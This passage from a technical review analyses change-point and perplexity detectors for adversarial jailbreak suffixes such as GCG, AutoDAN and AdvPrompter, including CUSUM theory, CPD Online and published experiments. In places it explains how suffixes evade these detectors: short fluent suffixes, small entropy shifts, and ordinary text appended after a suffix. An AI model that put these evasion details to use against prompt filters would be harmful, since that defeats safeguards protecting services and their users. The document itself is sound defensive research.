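Lorden's theory also supplies a formula for the shortest achievable delay. Start adding up log-likelihood ratios at some token of ordinary text. The probability that the sum ever reaches $h$ is at most $e^{-h}$, and Lorden showed that a threshold of $\ln\gamma$ therefore guarantees an average run length of at least $\gamma$. After a change the sum grows by $D$ per token on average, so it needs about $\ln\gamma/D$ tokens to get there. No rule with the same run length can do better in the limit:

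$$\text{worst-case delay} \;\ge\; \frac{\ln\gamma}{D}\,(1+o(1)) \qquad (\gamma\to\infty).$$

The $o(1)$ term vanishes as $\gamma$ grows, but it can be large at the run lengths a prompt filter would use. The next table compares the leading term with Siegmund's approximation for a CUSUM with the ideal slack, both at a run length of 1,000 tokens.

| Shift in standard deviations | Evidence per token $D$ | $\ln\gamma/D$ | Mean delay of CUSUM |
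|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (gibberish at 8 nats) | 2 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 13.8 | 10.5 |
| 0.2 (fluent at 3.5 nats) | 0.02 | 345 | 111 |

For the fluent suffix, the leading term is three times too high, so it is not a strict minimum for the delay at this run length. It does correctly describe how the delay depends on the run length and the shift. A tenfold increase in run length adds only about one token to the delay for gibberish, because the delay depends on the logarithm of the run length. Halving the shift divides the evidence per token by four.

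### Scores other than the log-likelihood ratio

Practical detectors add up surprisal, entropy or the output of a trained classifier because the true log-likelihood ratio is unknown. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) derives how much these substitutes worsen detection.

Let $Y$ be the increment of any bounded score after subtracting the slack, with a negative mean before the change and a positive mean after it. Let $\omega$ be the positive number for which $\mathbb{E}_0[e^{\omega Y}]=1$. For a high threshold, the average run length is about $e^{\omega h}$ and the delay is about $h/\mathbb{E}_1[Y]$. Eliminating $h$ gives

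$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln\gamma}{I}, \qquad I = \omega\,\mathbb{E}_1[Y].$$

This has the same form as Lorden's bound, with the *information rate* $I$ in place of $D$. Itkin's theorem is that $I\le D$ for every such score, so that the delay exceeds the bound by the factor $D/I$. The proof needs only Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average:

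$$I - D = \mathbb{E}_1\!\left[\log\!\left(e^{\omega Y}\frac{p_0}{p_1}\right)\right] \le \log \mathbb{E}_1\!\left[e^{\omega Y}\frac{p_0}{p_1}\right] \le \log \mathbb{E}_0\big[e^{\omega Y}\big] = 0.$$

That the log-likelihood ratio is the best score was known before. The new part is a shortfall that one can measure on data.

In the normal example, the wrong slack lengthens the detection delay. For a shift $\delta$ and slack $k$, the equation for $\omega$ gives $\omega=2k$, and the information rate is $2k(\delta-k)$. This reaches $D=\delta^2/2$ only at $k=\delta/2$. With half the ideal slack, the rate is 75% of $D$ and the delay is a third longer. As the slack approaches zero, so does the rate. At exactly zero the theorem no longer applies, since the mean before the change is not negative, and the run length grows with the square of the threshold instead of exponentially. Itkin's condition for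 equality is that the score is an affine function of the log-likelihood ratio (a multiple of it plus a constant), but the slack must also match. Here $z$ is such a function, yet its rate is below $D$ at every slack except $\delta/2$.

Recalibrating a classifier's confidence by a constant factor cannot make detection quicker, because doubling every increment halves $\omega$ and leaves $I$ the same. A score can also miss the relevant difference entirely. If a suffix doubles the standard deviation of the measurements without changing their mean, each token supplies 0.81 nats of evidence, more than a mean shift of one standard deviation does, but a CUSUM of the raw measurements has no upward drift. A CUSUM of log-likelihood ratios would use the squares of the measurements and detect the change within about ten tokens. In Itkin's experiment, the trained score achieved an information rate of 0.78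 nats per token, while the estimated divergence was 3.5 nats.

### Dependence between tokens and errors in the baseline

Because hard passages cluster, neighbouring tokens in a prompt are not independent, and a run of high values is exactly what CUSUM looks for.

The size of the effect depends on the *long-run variance* $V$, which is the variance of a long sum divided by its number of terms. For independent measurements with variance 1, $V$ is 1. If neighbouring measurements have a correlation of 0.5, those two apart 0.25, and so on, $V$ is 3. With zero slack, the average run length then falls to roughly a third. With positive slack $k$ and threshold $h$, it grows like $e^{2kh/V}$ instead of $e^{2kh}$, so the exponent falls to a third and a run length in the millions can drop to the hundreds. Restoring the original run length requires roughly tripling the threshold, which also roughly triples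 the delay.

*Quickest Change Detection* (2012), another survey, treats dependent observations as a separate problem with its own theory. The defender can replace $p_0$ and $p_1$ with densities conditional on earlier measurements, but would then need one model of how surprisal or entropy evolves in ordinary text and another for suffixes.

The theory for dependent data can also give poor predictions over short distances. Itkin's score had a correlation of 0.94 between neighbouring tokens and a correlation time of about 22 tokens. The formula for independent data predicted a delay of 5.9 tokens and the formula for dependent data predicted 126, but the measured delay was 11.5 tokens among the cases the detector caught. Itkin attributes this to the alarm coming well within the correlation time, before the long-run variance became relevant. A typical suffix of 20 tokens is about as long as that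 correlation time.

An error in the baseline is damaging too. Suppose that a user's ordinary text, perhaps because it is in another language, averages 0.2 standard deviations above the assumed mean. Siegmund's formula then gives an average run length of about 200 tokens with slack 0.5 and threshold 5, and about 140 with slack 0 and threshold 29.5, instead of 940 in both cases. When the offset is smaller than the slack, the sum still tends to fall, but with zero slack any positive offset makes it drift up to the threshold.

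The practical answer to both problems is again to set the threshold from the scores of benign prompts, which already reflect their dependence and varied baselines. The theory then no longer guarantees the shortest possible delay.

### A suffix that ends

Lorden and Moustakides assume that a change lasts forever. A detector that needs 30 tokens to raise an alarm will detect a permanent change late, but it will usually miss a 20-token suffix altogether. A fast alarm has little value in itself here, since a service can read the whole prompt before it answers. Delay matters because the sum has to reach the threshold before the suffix ends.

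Sokolov and colleagues argue that changes of this sort need different criteria. Where a late alarm is as bad as none, they would maximize the probability of an alarm during the change and limit the probability of a false alarm in any stretch of $m$ tokens, given no earlier alarm. Keeping that false-alarm probability at or below 1% for every 100-token stretch guarantees an average run length of at least 9,901 tokens. A long average run length does not guarantee a low false-alarm probability in every stretch, however. A rule that never raises an alarm in the first 10,000 tokens, then almost always raises one immediately, has an average run length of at least 10,000 tokens but is useless. *Practical Aspects of False Alarm Control for Change Point Detection* makes a similar criticism and cites examples in which the average run length is infinite although the detection delay is finite.

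For many rules, false alarms arrive at a nearly constant rate, so one can convert the average run length to a false-alarm probability per prompt. An average run length of 1,000 tokens then means a false alarm in about 10% of 100-token prompts and 39% of 500-token prompts. CUSUM with zero slack is an exception, because its sum starts each prompt at zero and takes a long time to rise. Under a Brownian-motion approximation, a threshold of 27 gives an average run length of about 790 tokens. At a constant rate, that would mean false alarms in 12% of 100-token prompts, but the actual figure is about 1%, rising to 73% at 1,000 tokens. With slack 0.5 and a threshold that also gives 1% at 100 tokens, the figure at 1,000 tokens is only about 10%. A defender who uses zero slack therefore has particular reason to check false positives separately for long prompts.

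The choice of rule also depends on what the defender knows about the suffix's length. Sokolov and colleagues derive three rules from the same maximum-likelihood principle. If the defender knows nothing about the length, the rule is ordinary CUSUM. If the defender knows an upper limit, the rule is a CUSUM that considers only stretches up to that length. If the defender knows the exact length, the rule is a moving sum over a window of that length. For a shift in the mean of normally distributed surprisals, this moving sum amounts to windowed perplexity with overlapping windows, so the windowed filter is a sound method when the defender knows how long the suffix will be.

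Even with the ideal slack, CUSUM often misses short suffixes that cause only a small shift. At an average run length of 10,000 tokens, which gives a false alarm in about 1% of 100-token prompts, it takes 20 tokens on average to detect a shift of 0.85 standard deviations, or 2.1 nats per token with the noise in the example. Most 20-token suffixes with a smaller shift will end before they cause an alarm, though some will cause one by chance. The fluent suffix at 3.5 nats would have to sustain its excess for about 217 tokens, on average, to cause an alarm.

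## How CPD Online works

CPD Online runs Page's CUSUM on the next-token entropies of the user's message, using the system prompt as its sample of ordinary text. Alshaalan and Rodrigues based it on the observation that users' requests, harmful or not, have an entropy distribution similar to the system prompt's, while an optimized suffix often raises entropy and keeps it raised. The detector doesn't assess what a prompt asks for, so a harmful request without a suffix should pass, and handling it depends on the model's own training.

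### The baseline

The model computes a next-token distribution at every position of the system prompt. The detector takes the entropies of these distributions, $H_1^{\text{sys}}, \dots, H_m^{\text{sys}}$, and computes a centre and a scale:

$$\hat\mu = \operatorname{median}(H_i^{\text{sys}}), \qquad \hat\sigma = 1.4826 \times \operatorname{median}\big(|H_i^{\text{sys}} - \hat\mu|\big).$$

The second median is the *median absolute deviation*, or MAD. For normally distributed data, multiplying it by 1.4826 gives the standard deviation. A small positive floor on $\hat\sigma$ prevents division by zero.

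Suppose a very short system prompt has entropies of 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 nats. The median is 2. The distances from it are 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, with a median of 0.5, so the scale is 0.741. If the last entropy were 8 instead of 3, the median and the scale would stay the same, but the mean would rise from 2 to 3. A suffix with entropies slightly above 3 would look normal relative to that mean.

The detector standardizes the entropy at each position of the user's message:

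$$Z_t = \frac{H_t^{\text{usr}} - \hat\mu}{\hat\sigma}.$$

When the slack is zero, dividing every measurement by $\hat\sigma$ divides the whole CUSUM by $\hat\sigma$, so a defender who tunes the alarm threshold for one model and one system prompt would flag the same prompts with any other scale. The MAD matters when the slack is not zero, or when the defender wants to reuse a threshold in another deployment.

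An error in the centre $\hat\mu$ acts exactly like slack, positive if $\hat\mu$ is too high and negative if it is too low. Such errors are likely when the system prompt is only one sentence long. With 15 independent, normally distributed entropies, the median has a standard error of about 0.32 standard deviations, and an error of that size adds up to about 19 standard deviations over a 60-token message. With 500 entropies, the standard error falls to 0.06. The error is the same for every user, so tuning the threshold on prompts scored with the same baseline compensates for part of it.

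Using the median makes the average $Z_t$ positive when entropies are skewed, with many low values and a few high ones, because the mean is then above the median. This happens even on text that matches the system prompt perfectly. If entropies followed an exponential distribution, the sum would climb by about 0.43 per token. Alshaalan and Rodrigues mention some upward drift on benign prompts, which a slack of 0.5 reduces, but they do not attribute it to skewness.

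### The sum, the alarm and the estimated start

The CUSUM starts at zero at the first user token and adds up the $Z_t$ with slack $k=0$. When it reaches $h$, the detector raises an alarm and estimates that the suffix starts at the token after the last reset.

The next table shows a four-token request followed by a four-token suffix. It uses the baseline from the short system prompt and an alarm threshold of 5.

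| Token | Part of the message | Entropy | $Z_t$ | $W_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | request | 2.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | request | 3.5 | 2.02 | 2.02 |
| 3 | request | 1.2 | −1.08 | 0.94 |
| 4 | request | 1.1 | −1.21 | 0.00 |
| 5 | suffix | 3.2 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| 6 | suffix | 3.0 | 1.35 | 2.97 |
| 7 | suffix | 3.4 | 1.89 | 4.86 |
| 8 | suffix | 3.1 | 1.48 | 6.34 |

The alarm comes at token 8, the fourth token of the suffix. The last reset was at token 4, so the method correctly estimates that the suffix starts at token 5. Token 2, which is part of the request, has the highest entropy in the message, so a filter that tested each token's entropy separately could not flag this suffix without also flagging the request when it appears without the suffix.

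The estimate depends on the sum returning to zero before the suffix. Without token 4, the suffix would start with the sum at 0.94. The alarm would come one suffix token earlier, but the last reset would be at token 1, so the detector would place the start of the suffix at the harmless spike in the request.

The entropy of the first suffix token depends only on the request before it. In the example it is high, as it might be after a finished sentence that could continue in many ways. If it were 2.0 instead, the sum would stay at zero for one more token, the estimated start would be one token late, and the sum would reach only 4.72 by the end of the suffix, too low for an alarm.

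The algorithm stops at the first alarm, which is enough for a yes-or-no decision. To rank prompts, as AUROC requires, Alshaalan and Rodrigues use the highest value the sum reaches over the whole message, so the detector has to process the message to the end.

### Why a fluent suffix might raise entropy

Alshaalan and Rodrigues reason that higher entropy leaves an attacker more plausible tokens to choose from without losing fluency. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and the next most likely token 0.09. Replacing the first with the second raises the surprisal at that position from 0.11 to 2.41 nats. If sixteen tokens are equally likely, the attacker can choose any of them at the same surprisal of 2.77 nats. Twenty such positions in a row allow about $10^{24}$ equally fluent sequences, and the attack succeeds if any one of them makes the model comply.

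Research on watermarking describes the same constraint. A watermark is a hidden statistical signal that a program adds to generated text by influencing the choice of tokens. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) explains that low-entropy text, such as the opening of a standard line of code, is difficult to watermark because changing the tokens may produce unexpected ones that degrade the text. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) likewise argues that a watermark readers will not notice needs high entropy in the model's distribution over texts.

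The argument also explains how a suffix could get past a perplexity filter and still trigger an entropy detector. Suppose that at every position the best candidate has probability 0.2 and eighty others have 0.01 each. A suffix made entirely of best candidates has a surprisal of 1.61 nats per token and a perplexity of 5, which is very low. Its entropy is 4.0 nats at every position. (The authors' lay summary describes the detector as tracking how surprised the model is, but surprisal would be low here.)

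This is a conjecture about how searches behave. It shows that uncertain positions make a search easier, but not that successful suffixes mostly consist of them. A preference for probable tokens could also lead a search to stretches where the model is confident and both surprisal and entropy are low. The argument also fits some attacks better than others. AutoDAN by Zhu and colleagues and BEAST choose among the model's likely tokens one position at a time, but AdvPrompter is a trained model that writes a suffix without searching at each position. Elsewhere in the paper, Alshaalan and Rodrigues instead attribute the entropy changes to artifacts of gradient-based optimization, an explanation that does not obviously cover a genetic algorithm.

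The support for the conjecture comes from CUSUM curves for Alshaalan and Rodrigues's attacks on LLaMA-2-7B. They aligned the curves at the token where each suffix begins and plotted the median and interquartile range for each attack family. The sum rises quickly after the start of a GCG suffix. For AutoDAN and AdvPrompter it rises more gradually and varies more between prompts. On benign prompts, frequent resets keep it low. The curves show that the sum tends to rise in these suffixes on this model, but they don't show why. In the AdvPrompter example on their conference poster, the suffix looks like an image link containing a long run of digits. Such digits are hard to predict in any text, so a user who pastes a similar link could produce some of the same entropies.

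Suffixes may not shift entropy in the same direction on every model. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary prompts with plain harmful requests that had no optimized suffix. It measured entropy by converting each model's internal state at a middle layer into a next-token distribution. Relative to the ordinary prompts, entropy tended to fall over the course of a harmful request in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and to rise in Gemma-7b. This does not contradict the curves for suffixes, which are a different kind of text, but it makes it unsafe to assume that a direction found on one model will hold on another. CPD Online's one-sided sum cannot detect a suffix that lowers entropy.

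### The shift that a suffix needs

For LLaMA-2-7B, the poster gives a threshold of $h=43.9$ at zero slack. If the sum is at zero when a suffix of $L$ tokens begins, the mean $Z_t$ over the suffix must be at least about $43.9/L$ to trigger an alarm by its last token. The last two columns below convert this mean into entropy using the example's baseline (a median of 2 nats and a scale of 0.741), which is not LLaMA-2-7B's own. The final column gives the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy. At the baseline median, that number is about 7.

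| Suffix length | Mean shift needed, in scale units | Mean entropy in the example | Equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.39 | 5.25 | 190 |
| 30 | 1.46 | 3.08 | 22 |
| 60 | 0.73 | 2.54 | 13 |

To be detected, a 10-token suffix would have to leave the model choosing among the equivalent of 190 tokens at every position, which fluent text is unlikely to do. A 60-token suffix needs less than twice the baseline number of options. The 20-token suffixes that Jain and colleagues used would need a shift of 2.2 scale units, which gibberish may well produce but fluent text may not. CPD Online is therefore better at detecting long suffixes that raise entropy moderately and steadily, and will tend to miss short, fluent ones, even if they are effective attacks.

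Detection is easier when the request leaves the sum above zero. If the sum is 7 when the suffix starts, the required shift falls from 4.39 to 3.69 for a 10-token suffix and from 0.73 to 0.62 for a 60-token suffix.

By the same division, a harmless 500-token passage reaches the threshold if its entropy averages only 0.09 scale units above the baseline. Pasted documents and long conversations could easily differ from the system prompt by that much, so a threshold tuned on short questions may give many false alarms on them. A positive slack would guard against this, but it would also raise the shift needed to detect any suffix by the amount of the slack.

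### Requirements and cost

CPD Online uses entropy, so it needs the full next-token distribution at every position of the prompt. Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggest that customers might estimate uncertainty from repeated samples if a service returns only text, but they leave this as an open problem.

The second requirement is a fixed system prompt. Editing the prompt changes both the baseline and the model's predictions for the user's message, so the defender should recheck the threshold afterward. The paper defines the method for one system prompt followed by one user message. It does not cover text that an attacker places before the request or plants in a document that the model retrieves.

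The third is data for choosing $h$. Alshaalan and Rodrigues call the detector training-free. They train no network weights, but they do choose $h$ by maximizing F1 on labelled attacks and benign prompts. A defender without examples of attacks could set $h$ from benign prompts alone, but would not know how many attacks the detector misses.

Once the entropy is available, the detector performs one standardization, one addition and a few comparisons per token, so its running time grows in proportion to the length of the prompt. It stores only the current sum, the sum's highest value and the position of the last reset, which keeps memory use constant. The baseline has to be computed only once per deployment.

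Computing the entropies takes more work than updating the running sum, because each entropy is itself a sum over the whole vocabulary, about 32,000 terms for LLaMA-2. Alshaalan and Rodrigues treat the distributions as a by-product of the model's normal work, but software that generates text needs only the distribution at the last prompt position, and some of it skips the others. SemanticDiff's *Reducing memory usage* describes how Hugging Face's model library stopped computing the unneeded scores by default for certain models, including Llama. A defender would have to restore that step. For a 2,000-token prompt and 32,000 possible tokens, it produces 64 million scores, which take up 256 megabytes at four bytes each unless the program processes the prompt in blocks. This still uses far fewer computing resources than running a second language model on every prompt.

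Alshaalan and Rodrigues state that the optimality theorems for CUSUM do not cover their detector, because entropy is not a log-likelihood ratio and neighbouring tokens are dependent. They also warn that attackers may design suffixes that keep the entropy shift small. They advise using CPD Online as a first-stage signal alongside a semantic classifier, recalibrating it periodically, and checking its false positives separately for each language and subject.

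## Experiments on gibberish suffixes

Three groups tested perplexity-based detectors against GCG within four months of its release in July 2023. All three detectors caught nearly every attack. They differed much more in how they treated ordinary prompts and in how improbable a suffix had to be before they flagged it.

### Perplexity and length together

Alon and Kamfonas ran the public GCG code against Vicuna-7B for 67 harmful requests, which took 50 hours on one GPU. They collected 1,407 prompts, which is 67 times 21, so the set probably contains twenty search results for each request plus the starting prompt, whose suffix is a row of exclamation marks. They counted the exclamation-mark prompts as harmless and all the others as attacks, whether or not the suffix made a model comply.

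They added 79 human-written jailbreaks and 174,923 benign prompts from seven public collections, and used GPT-2 to compute the perplexity of every prompt. Then they compared a single perplexity threshold with a classifier that used both perplexity and the number of tokens. The classifier, LightGBM, builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. They used half of the attacks and 70% of the benign prompts for training, and the rest for tuning and testing.

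Their measure was F2, which counts a missed attack four times as heavily as a false alarm:

$$F_2 = \frac{5\,tp}{5\,tp + 4\,fn + fp}.$$

Alon and Kamfonas report F2 on the test set with and without its 23 human-written jailbreaks. If the perplexity thresholds missed all 23, as the classifier did, the two scores are enough to estimate how many attacks each threshold caught and how many benign prompts it flagged. The last two columns show these estimates, except for the classifier's 355, which comes from the paper.

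| Detector | F2, all attacks | F2, GCG only | GCG attacks caught, of 359 | False alarms, of about 26,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% | at least 350 | 230 to 270 |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% | 327 to 342 | 20 to 90 |
| Classifier | 94.2% | 99.1% | 355 | about 1 |

The threshold of 400 catches practically every GCG prompt and flags about 1% of benign ones. Raising it to 1,000 removes most of the false alarms but misses 5% to 9% of the attacks. The classifier avoids nearly all of this trade-off by also using length.

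The paper says that all the attacks the classifier missed were human-written, but its table of test results also lists four missed GCG prompts. The F2 score of 99.1% is consistent with those four misses.

One false alarm in 26,000 is a low rate, but it depends on which benign prompts were tested. Two thirds of them came from a single set of training instructions, and another 15,000 or so were reading passages that Alon and Kamfonas put into fixed templates. Only 6,994, or 4%, were messages that people had sent to GPT-4. These messages included many of the short, odd inputs that perplexity filters handle poorly, so a service with real users should expect more false alarms. Alon and Kamfonas list the lack of realistic traffic among the study's limitations.

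### Why perplexity falls with length

Part of the relationship between perplexity and length in the GCG prompts is arithmetic. The dilution formula for whole-prompt perplexity is easier to read here in terms of the total length $T$. If a suffix of $m$ tokens averages $s$ nats and the request averages $r$, then

$$\log \mathrm{PPL} = r + \frac{m(s-r)}{T}.$$

Suppose that every request averages 3 nats per token and every suffix has 20 tokens averaging 11 nats each. A 30-token prompt then has a perplexity of about 4,200, a 40-token prompt about 1,100 and a 60-token prompt about 290. Perplexity drops only because the request gets longer, since the suffixes are all equally improbable. On logarithmic axes, these points lie close to a straight line, which could be mistaken for a power law in length.

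A classifier trained on such prompts learns the combinations of perplexity and length typical of short harmful requests with 20-token suffixes. If the request were long enough, the same suffix would raise the prompt's perplexity so little that the prompt would resemble ordinary ones. The 99.1% result therefore applies to requests about as long as those Alon and Kamfonas used.

The two features can be combined into a better signal by multiplying $\log\mathrm{PPL}-r$ by $T$. The product is $m(s-r)$, the suffix's total excess surprisal, which is 160 nats in this example regardless of prompt length. Decision trees could approximate this product if the training attacks covered a wide range of lengths, but trees trained only on short prompts cannot extrapolate it to longer ones. A detector that adds up excess surprisal token by token computes the total directly.

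Alon and Kamfonas also do not say whether they kept all twenty suffixes for a request in the same part of the data. If they split the prompts at random, the training set contained attacks with the same request and nearly the same length as most test attacks.

### Jailbreaks written by people

The classifier missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks in the test set. These are not optimized suffixes, and their perplexities were similar to those of ordinary text. Alon and Kamfonas presented this as a limit of the method.

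Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, found the same limit with newer prompts. They collected 100 jailbreaks that used role play, invented personas and similar framing, and ran a perplexity detector with a ten-token sliding window. The detector flagged none of 3,000 records (100 prompts × six models × five thresholds), although 346 were successful jailbreaks. The records cover only 100 prompts, and the thresholds were on a different scale from 400 and 1,000. Still, Pratap and colleagues report that the jailbreaks had perplexities at or below the benign range, in which case no threshold would have separated them.

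### Filters that use the protected model

Jain and colleagues used each of five chat models to compute the perplexity of its own input. This tests whether a suffix found on Vicuna and Guanaco also has high perplexity under models not used in the search. They set each threshold at the highest score of any plain AdvBench request and used ten-token chunks for the windowed filter.

The whole-prompt filter let through 1% of attacks on ChatGLM and none on the other four models, and the windowed filter let through none on any model. If these rates come from 100 test prompts per model, as in the paper's experiments with modified attacks, a result of zero is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

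The whole-prompt filter did so well partly because AdvBench requests are short and barely dilute a 20-token suffix. The experiment therefore doesn't test the weakness that windows are supposed to fix.

Jain and colleagues then ran the filters on AlpacaEval, a collection of ordinary instructions, and measured how many passed.

| Model | Benign prompts passed, whole-prompt | Benign prompts passed, windowed |
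|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 88.9% | 85.2% |
| Falcon | 97.3% | 96.2% |
| Guanaco | 94.3% | 83.9% |
| ChatGLM | 95.7% | 97.5% |
| MPT | 92.4% | 92.9% |
| Average | 93.7% | 91.1% |

On average, the whole-prompt filter flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions and the windowed filter 8.9%. Jain and colleagues called the loss of about one benign prompt in ten untenable. They suggested that a service could pass suspicious prompts to another defence, such as automatic paraphrasing, instead of refusing them. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, the windowed filter raises almost 900 false alarms for each attack it catches, so the service must treat flagged prompts in a way that is acceptable to ordinary users.

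Much of this comes from setting the threshold at the highest perplexity among AdvBench's roughly 500 requests. If ordinary instructions had the same distribution of perplexity, about 1 in 501, or 0.2%, would exceed that threshold. The observed rates are 30 to 45 times higher. AdvBench requests are grammatical English sentences of similar length and style, while people ask chatbots about all sorts of things, so a threshold based on AdvBench is too low for ordinary instructions.

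A maximum is also unstable, because a single odd request determines it. This may be why the windowed filter flagged 16% of benign prompts on Guanaco and only 2.5% on ChatGLM. Choosing the threshold from a sample of benign traffic would avoid both problems. The pass rates of zero suggest that the threshold could have been higher, but Jain and colleagues report only one threshold per model for unmodified GCG attacks, so how much higher is unknown.

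The benefit of blocking a suffix also varied by model. GCG succeeded in only 4% of attempts on ChatGLM, so the whole-prompt filter flagged 4.3% of ordinary prompts to stop an attack that rarely worked. On Guanaco, GCG succeeded 96% of the time, so the same kind of filter prevented far more successful attacks while flagging a similar share of ordinary prompts.

### Labelling each token

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, gave every token its own label. Let $c_i$ be 0 if token $i$ is ordinary and 1 if it is adversarial. An ordinary token has the probability $p_{0,i}$ that GPT-2 gives it after the preceding text. For adversarial tokens, Hu and colleagues considered the true distribution too complicated to model, so they assumed that each is a uniform random draw from the $U$ printable tokens, which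 makes $p_{1,i}=1/U$. Their method then chooses the labels that solve

$$\min_{c}\; -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[(1-c_i)\log p_{0,i}+c_i\log p_{1,i}\big]+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}|c_{i+1}-c_i|+\mu\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i.$$

The first sum measures how poorly the labels fit the text. The second adds a penalty $\lambda$ each time the label switches, so that one rare word in a normal sentence does not get a different label from its neighbours. The last term penalizes adversarial labels if $\mu$ is positive and favours them if it is negative. The default values were $\lambda=20$ and $\mu=-1$. The method sets the two probabilities equal at the first token to offset its high surprisal.

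A prompt of $n$ tokens has $2^n$ possible labellings, but dynamic programming finds the best one in one forward and one backward pass. After each token, the program stores only two numbers, the lowest objective value among labellings that end in "ordinary" and the lowest among those that end in "adversarial". For each possible label of the next token, it compares keeping that label from the previous token with switching to it, which adds a penalty of $\lambda$.

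The following example uses $\lambda=2$. The evidence column shows how much better an adversarial label fits each token than an ordinary label does, after including $\mu$. Costs are relative to labelling every token ordinary.

| Token | Part of the prompt | Evidence | Lowest cost ending in "ordinary" | Lowest cost ending in "adversarial" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | request | −6 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | request | −7 | 0 | 9 |
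| 3 | suffix | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | suffix | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | suffix | 2 | 0 | −1 |

At the end, the adversarial column has the lower loss, so token 5 gets the adversarial label. Tracing the choices back labels tokens 3 and 4 adversarial and tokens 1 and 2 ordinary. Token 4 looks ordinary by itself, but labeling it ordinary would add two switches between labels.

A second version of the method treats the labels as random and computes the probability that each token is adversarial. It also computes the probability that the prompt contains no adversarial tokens. This second probability was about $10^{-27}$ for one well-known GCG prompt and 0.99997 for the same request without the suffix.

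Hu and colleagues tested both versions on 107 requests with GCG suffixes and 107 plain requests from the same source. Both classified all 214 prompts correctly. Results for individual tokens were good but not perfect:

| Version | Token precision | Token recall | Token F1 | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best labelling | 0.892 | 0.984 | 0.935 | 0.879 |
| Probabilities | 0.900 | 0.984 | 0.940 | 0.886 |

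Overlap is the number of adversarial tokens that the method marked, divided by the number of tokens that are adversarial, marked, or both. Recall is higher than precision because the method tends to mark too many tokens. For every 100 suffix tokens, it also marked about 12 tokens of the request.

Hu and colleagues later tuned $\lambda$ and $\mu$ separately for eight language models. Token F1 rose to 0.976 for the same small GPT-2 and to 0.999 for the largest Llama 2 chat model. They tried 861 combinations per model and kept the one with the best overlap. They do not mention using separate data to choose it, so the tuned scores are probably somewhat optimistic, and the default scores are the safer guide. The small GPT-2 runs on an ordinary processor in less than a gigabyte of memory.

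The perfect result for whole prompts has a larger limitation, because the negative examples were all short harmful requests in plain English. They included no code, other languages, pasted documents or one-word messages. Even for more requests of the same kind, zero errors in 107 is consistent with a false positive rate of up to 2.8% at 95% confidence. Jain and colleagues also had no false alarms on plain AdvBench requests, but their filters flagged 6% to 9% of ordinary instructions.

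### The method as change-point detection

Truong, Oudre and Vayatis (2018), in *Selective review of offline change point detection methods*, distinguish online methods, which look for a change while data arrive, from offline methods, which divide a complete sequence into segments. When the number of changes is unknown, an offline method minimizes the total cost of the segments plus a penalty for complexity. The labelling objective has this form, with the negative log-likelihood as its cost and a penalty of $\lambda$ per change, and it is minimized exactly. This approach is simpler than many methods in the review because every segment must follow one of two fixed distributions, so there is nothing to estimate within a segment.

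The evidence for each token is a log-likelihood ratio. Since $-\log p_{0,i}$ is the surprisal $s_i$,

$$\log\frac{p_{1,i}}{p_{0,i}} = s_i - \log U.$$

Compared with calling everything ordinary, a labelling therefore changes the objective by

$$\sum_i c_i\,(\log U+\mu-s_i) + \lambda\times(\text{number of switches}).$$

This change is the sum of separate contributions from each adversarial stretch. If the total is negative, at least one stretch must have a negative contribution by itself. The method thus flags a prompt exactly when some stretch satisfies

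$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{stretch}} \big(s_i-\log U-\mu\big) > \lambda\times(\text{its switches}).$$

A gibberish stretch that starts partway through the prompt and runs to the end requires one switch between ordinary text and gibberish, and a stretch with ordinary text on both sides requires two.

The left side is the sum that Page's CUSUM maximizes when it runs on surprisal with slack $k=\log U+\mu$. The method flags a prompt if CUSUM is above $\lambda$ at the last token or above $2\lambda$ anywhere, ignoring stretches that begin at the first token, which need one fewer switch. An attacker can therefore double the threshold for detection by adding ordinary text after the suffix. Working offline has little effect on whether the method flags a prompt, but it helps locate the suffix because later tokens can change the labels of earlier ones.

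GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens. If most of them are printable, $\log U$ is about 10.8 nats and the default slack is about 9.8. A suffix of $L$ tokens at the end of a prompt must then average more than

$$9.8+\frac{20}{L}$$

nats per token. For 20 tokens, the minimum is 10.8 nats, a perplexity of about 50,000. The suffix has to be as hard for GPT-2 to predict as a uniform random choice from its whole vocabulary. GPT-2 may split a 20-token Vicuna suffix into more pieces, which lowers the minimum slightly, to 10.3 nats for 40 tokens. Since the method caught all 107 attacks, every one of them must have contained a stretch this improbable.

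### Fluent text under the uniform assumption

The assumption about adversarial tokens suits gibberish. If they really were uniform draws, the evidence would be positive on average at every position. For a suffix whose tokens actually follow some other distribution $q$, the average evidence per token is

$$\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right] = D(q\,\|\,p_0)-D(q\,\|\,p_1),$$

where $D(q\,\|\,p)$ is the divergence between $q$ and $p$, with the average taken under $q$. Evidence accumulates only if the suffix is closer to random tokens than to the language model's own predictions. A search that favours probable text moves $q$ in the opposite direction.

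The fluent suffix from the earlier example averages 3.5 nats per token, so the evidence that it is adversarial is $3.5-10.8=-7.3$ nats per token, or −6.3 with the default $\mu$. At the default, the total is −126 nats over 20 tokens and −630 over 100. Sequential tests normally detect longer suffixes more easily, but here each additional token strengthens the case that the text is ordinary. Reducing the switching penalty to zero would not help either, because the method would then mark only individual tokens with a surprisal above 9.8 nats.

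The suffix does not have to be fluent to be treated as ordinary text. Under the default labelling, each token of the earlier gibberish suffix, at 8 nats, adds 1.8 nats of evidence for ordinary text.

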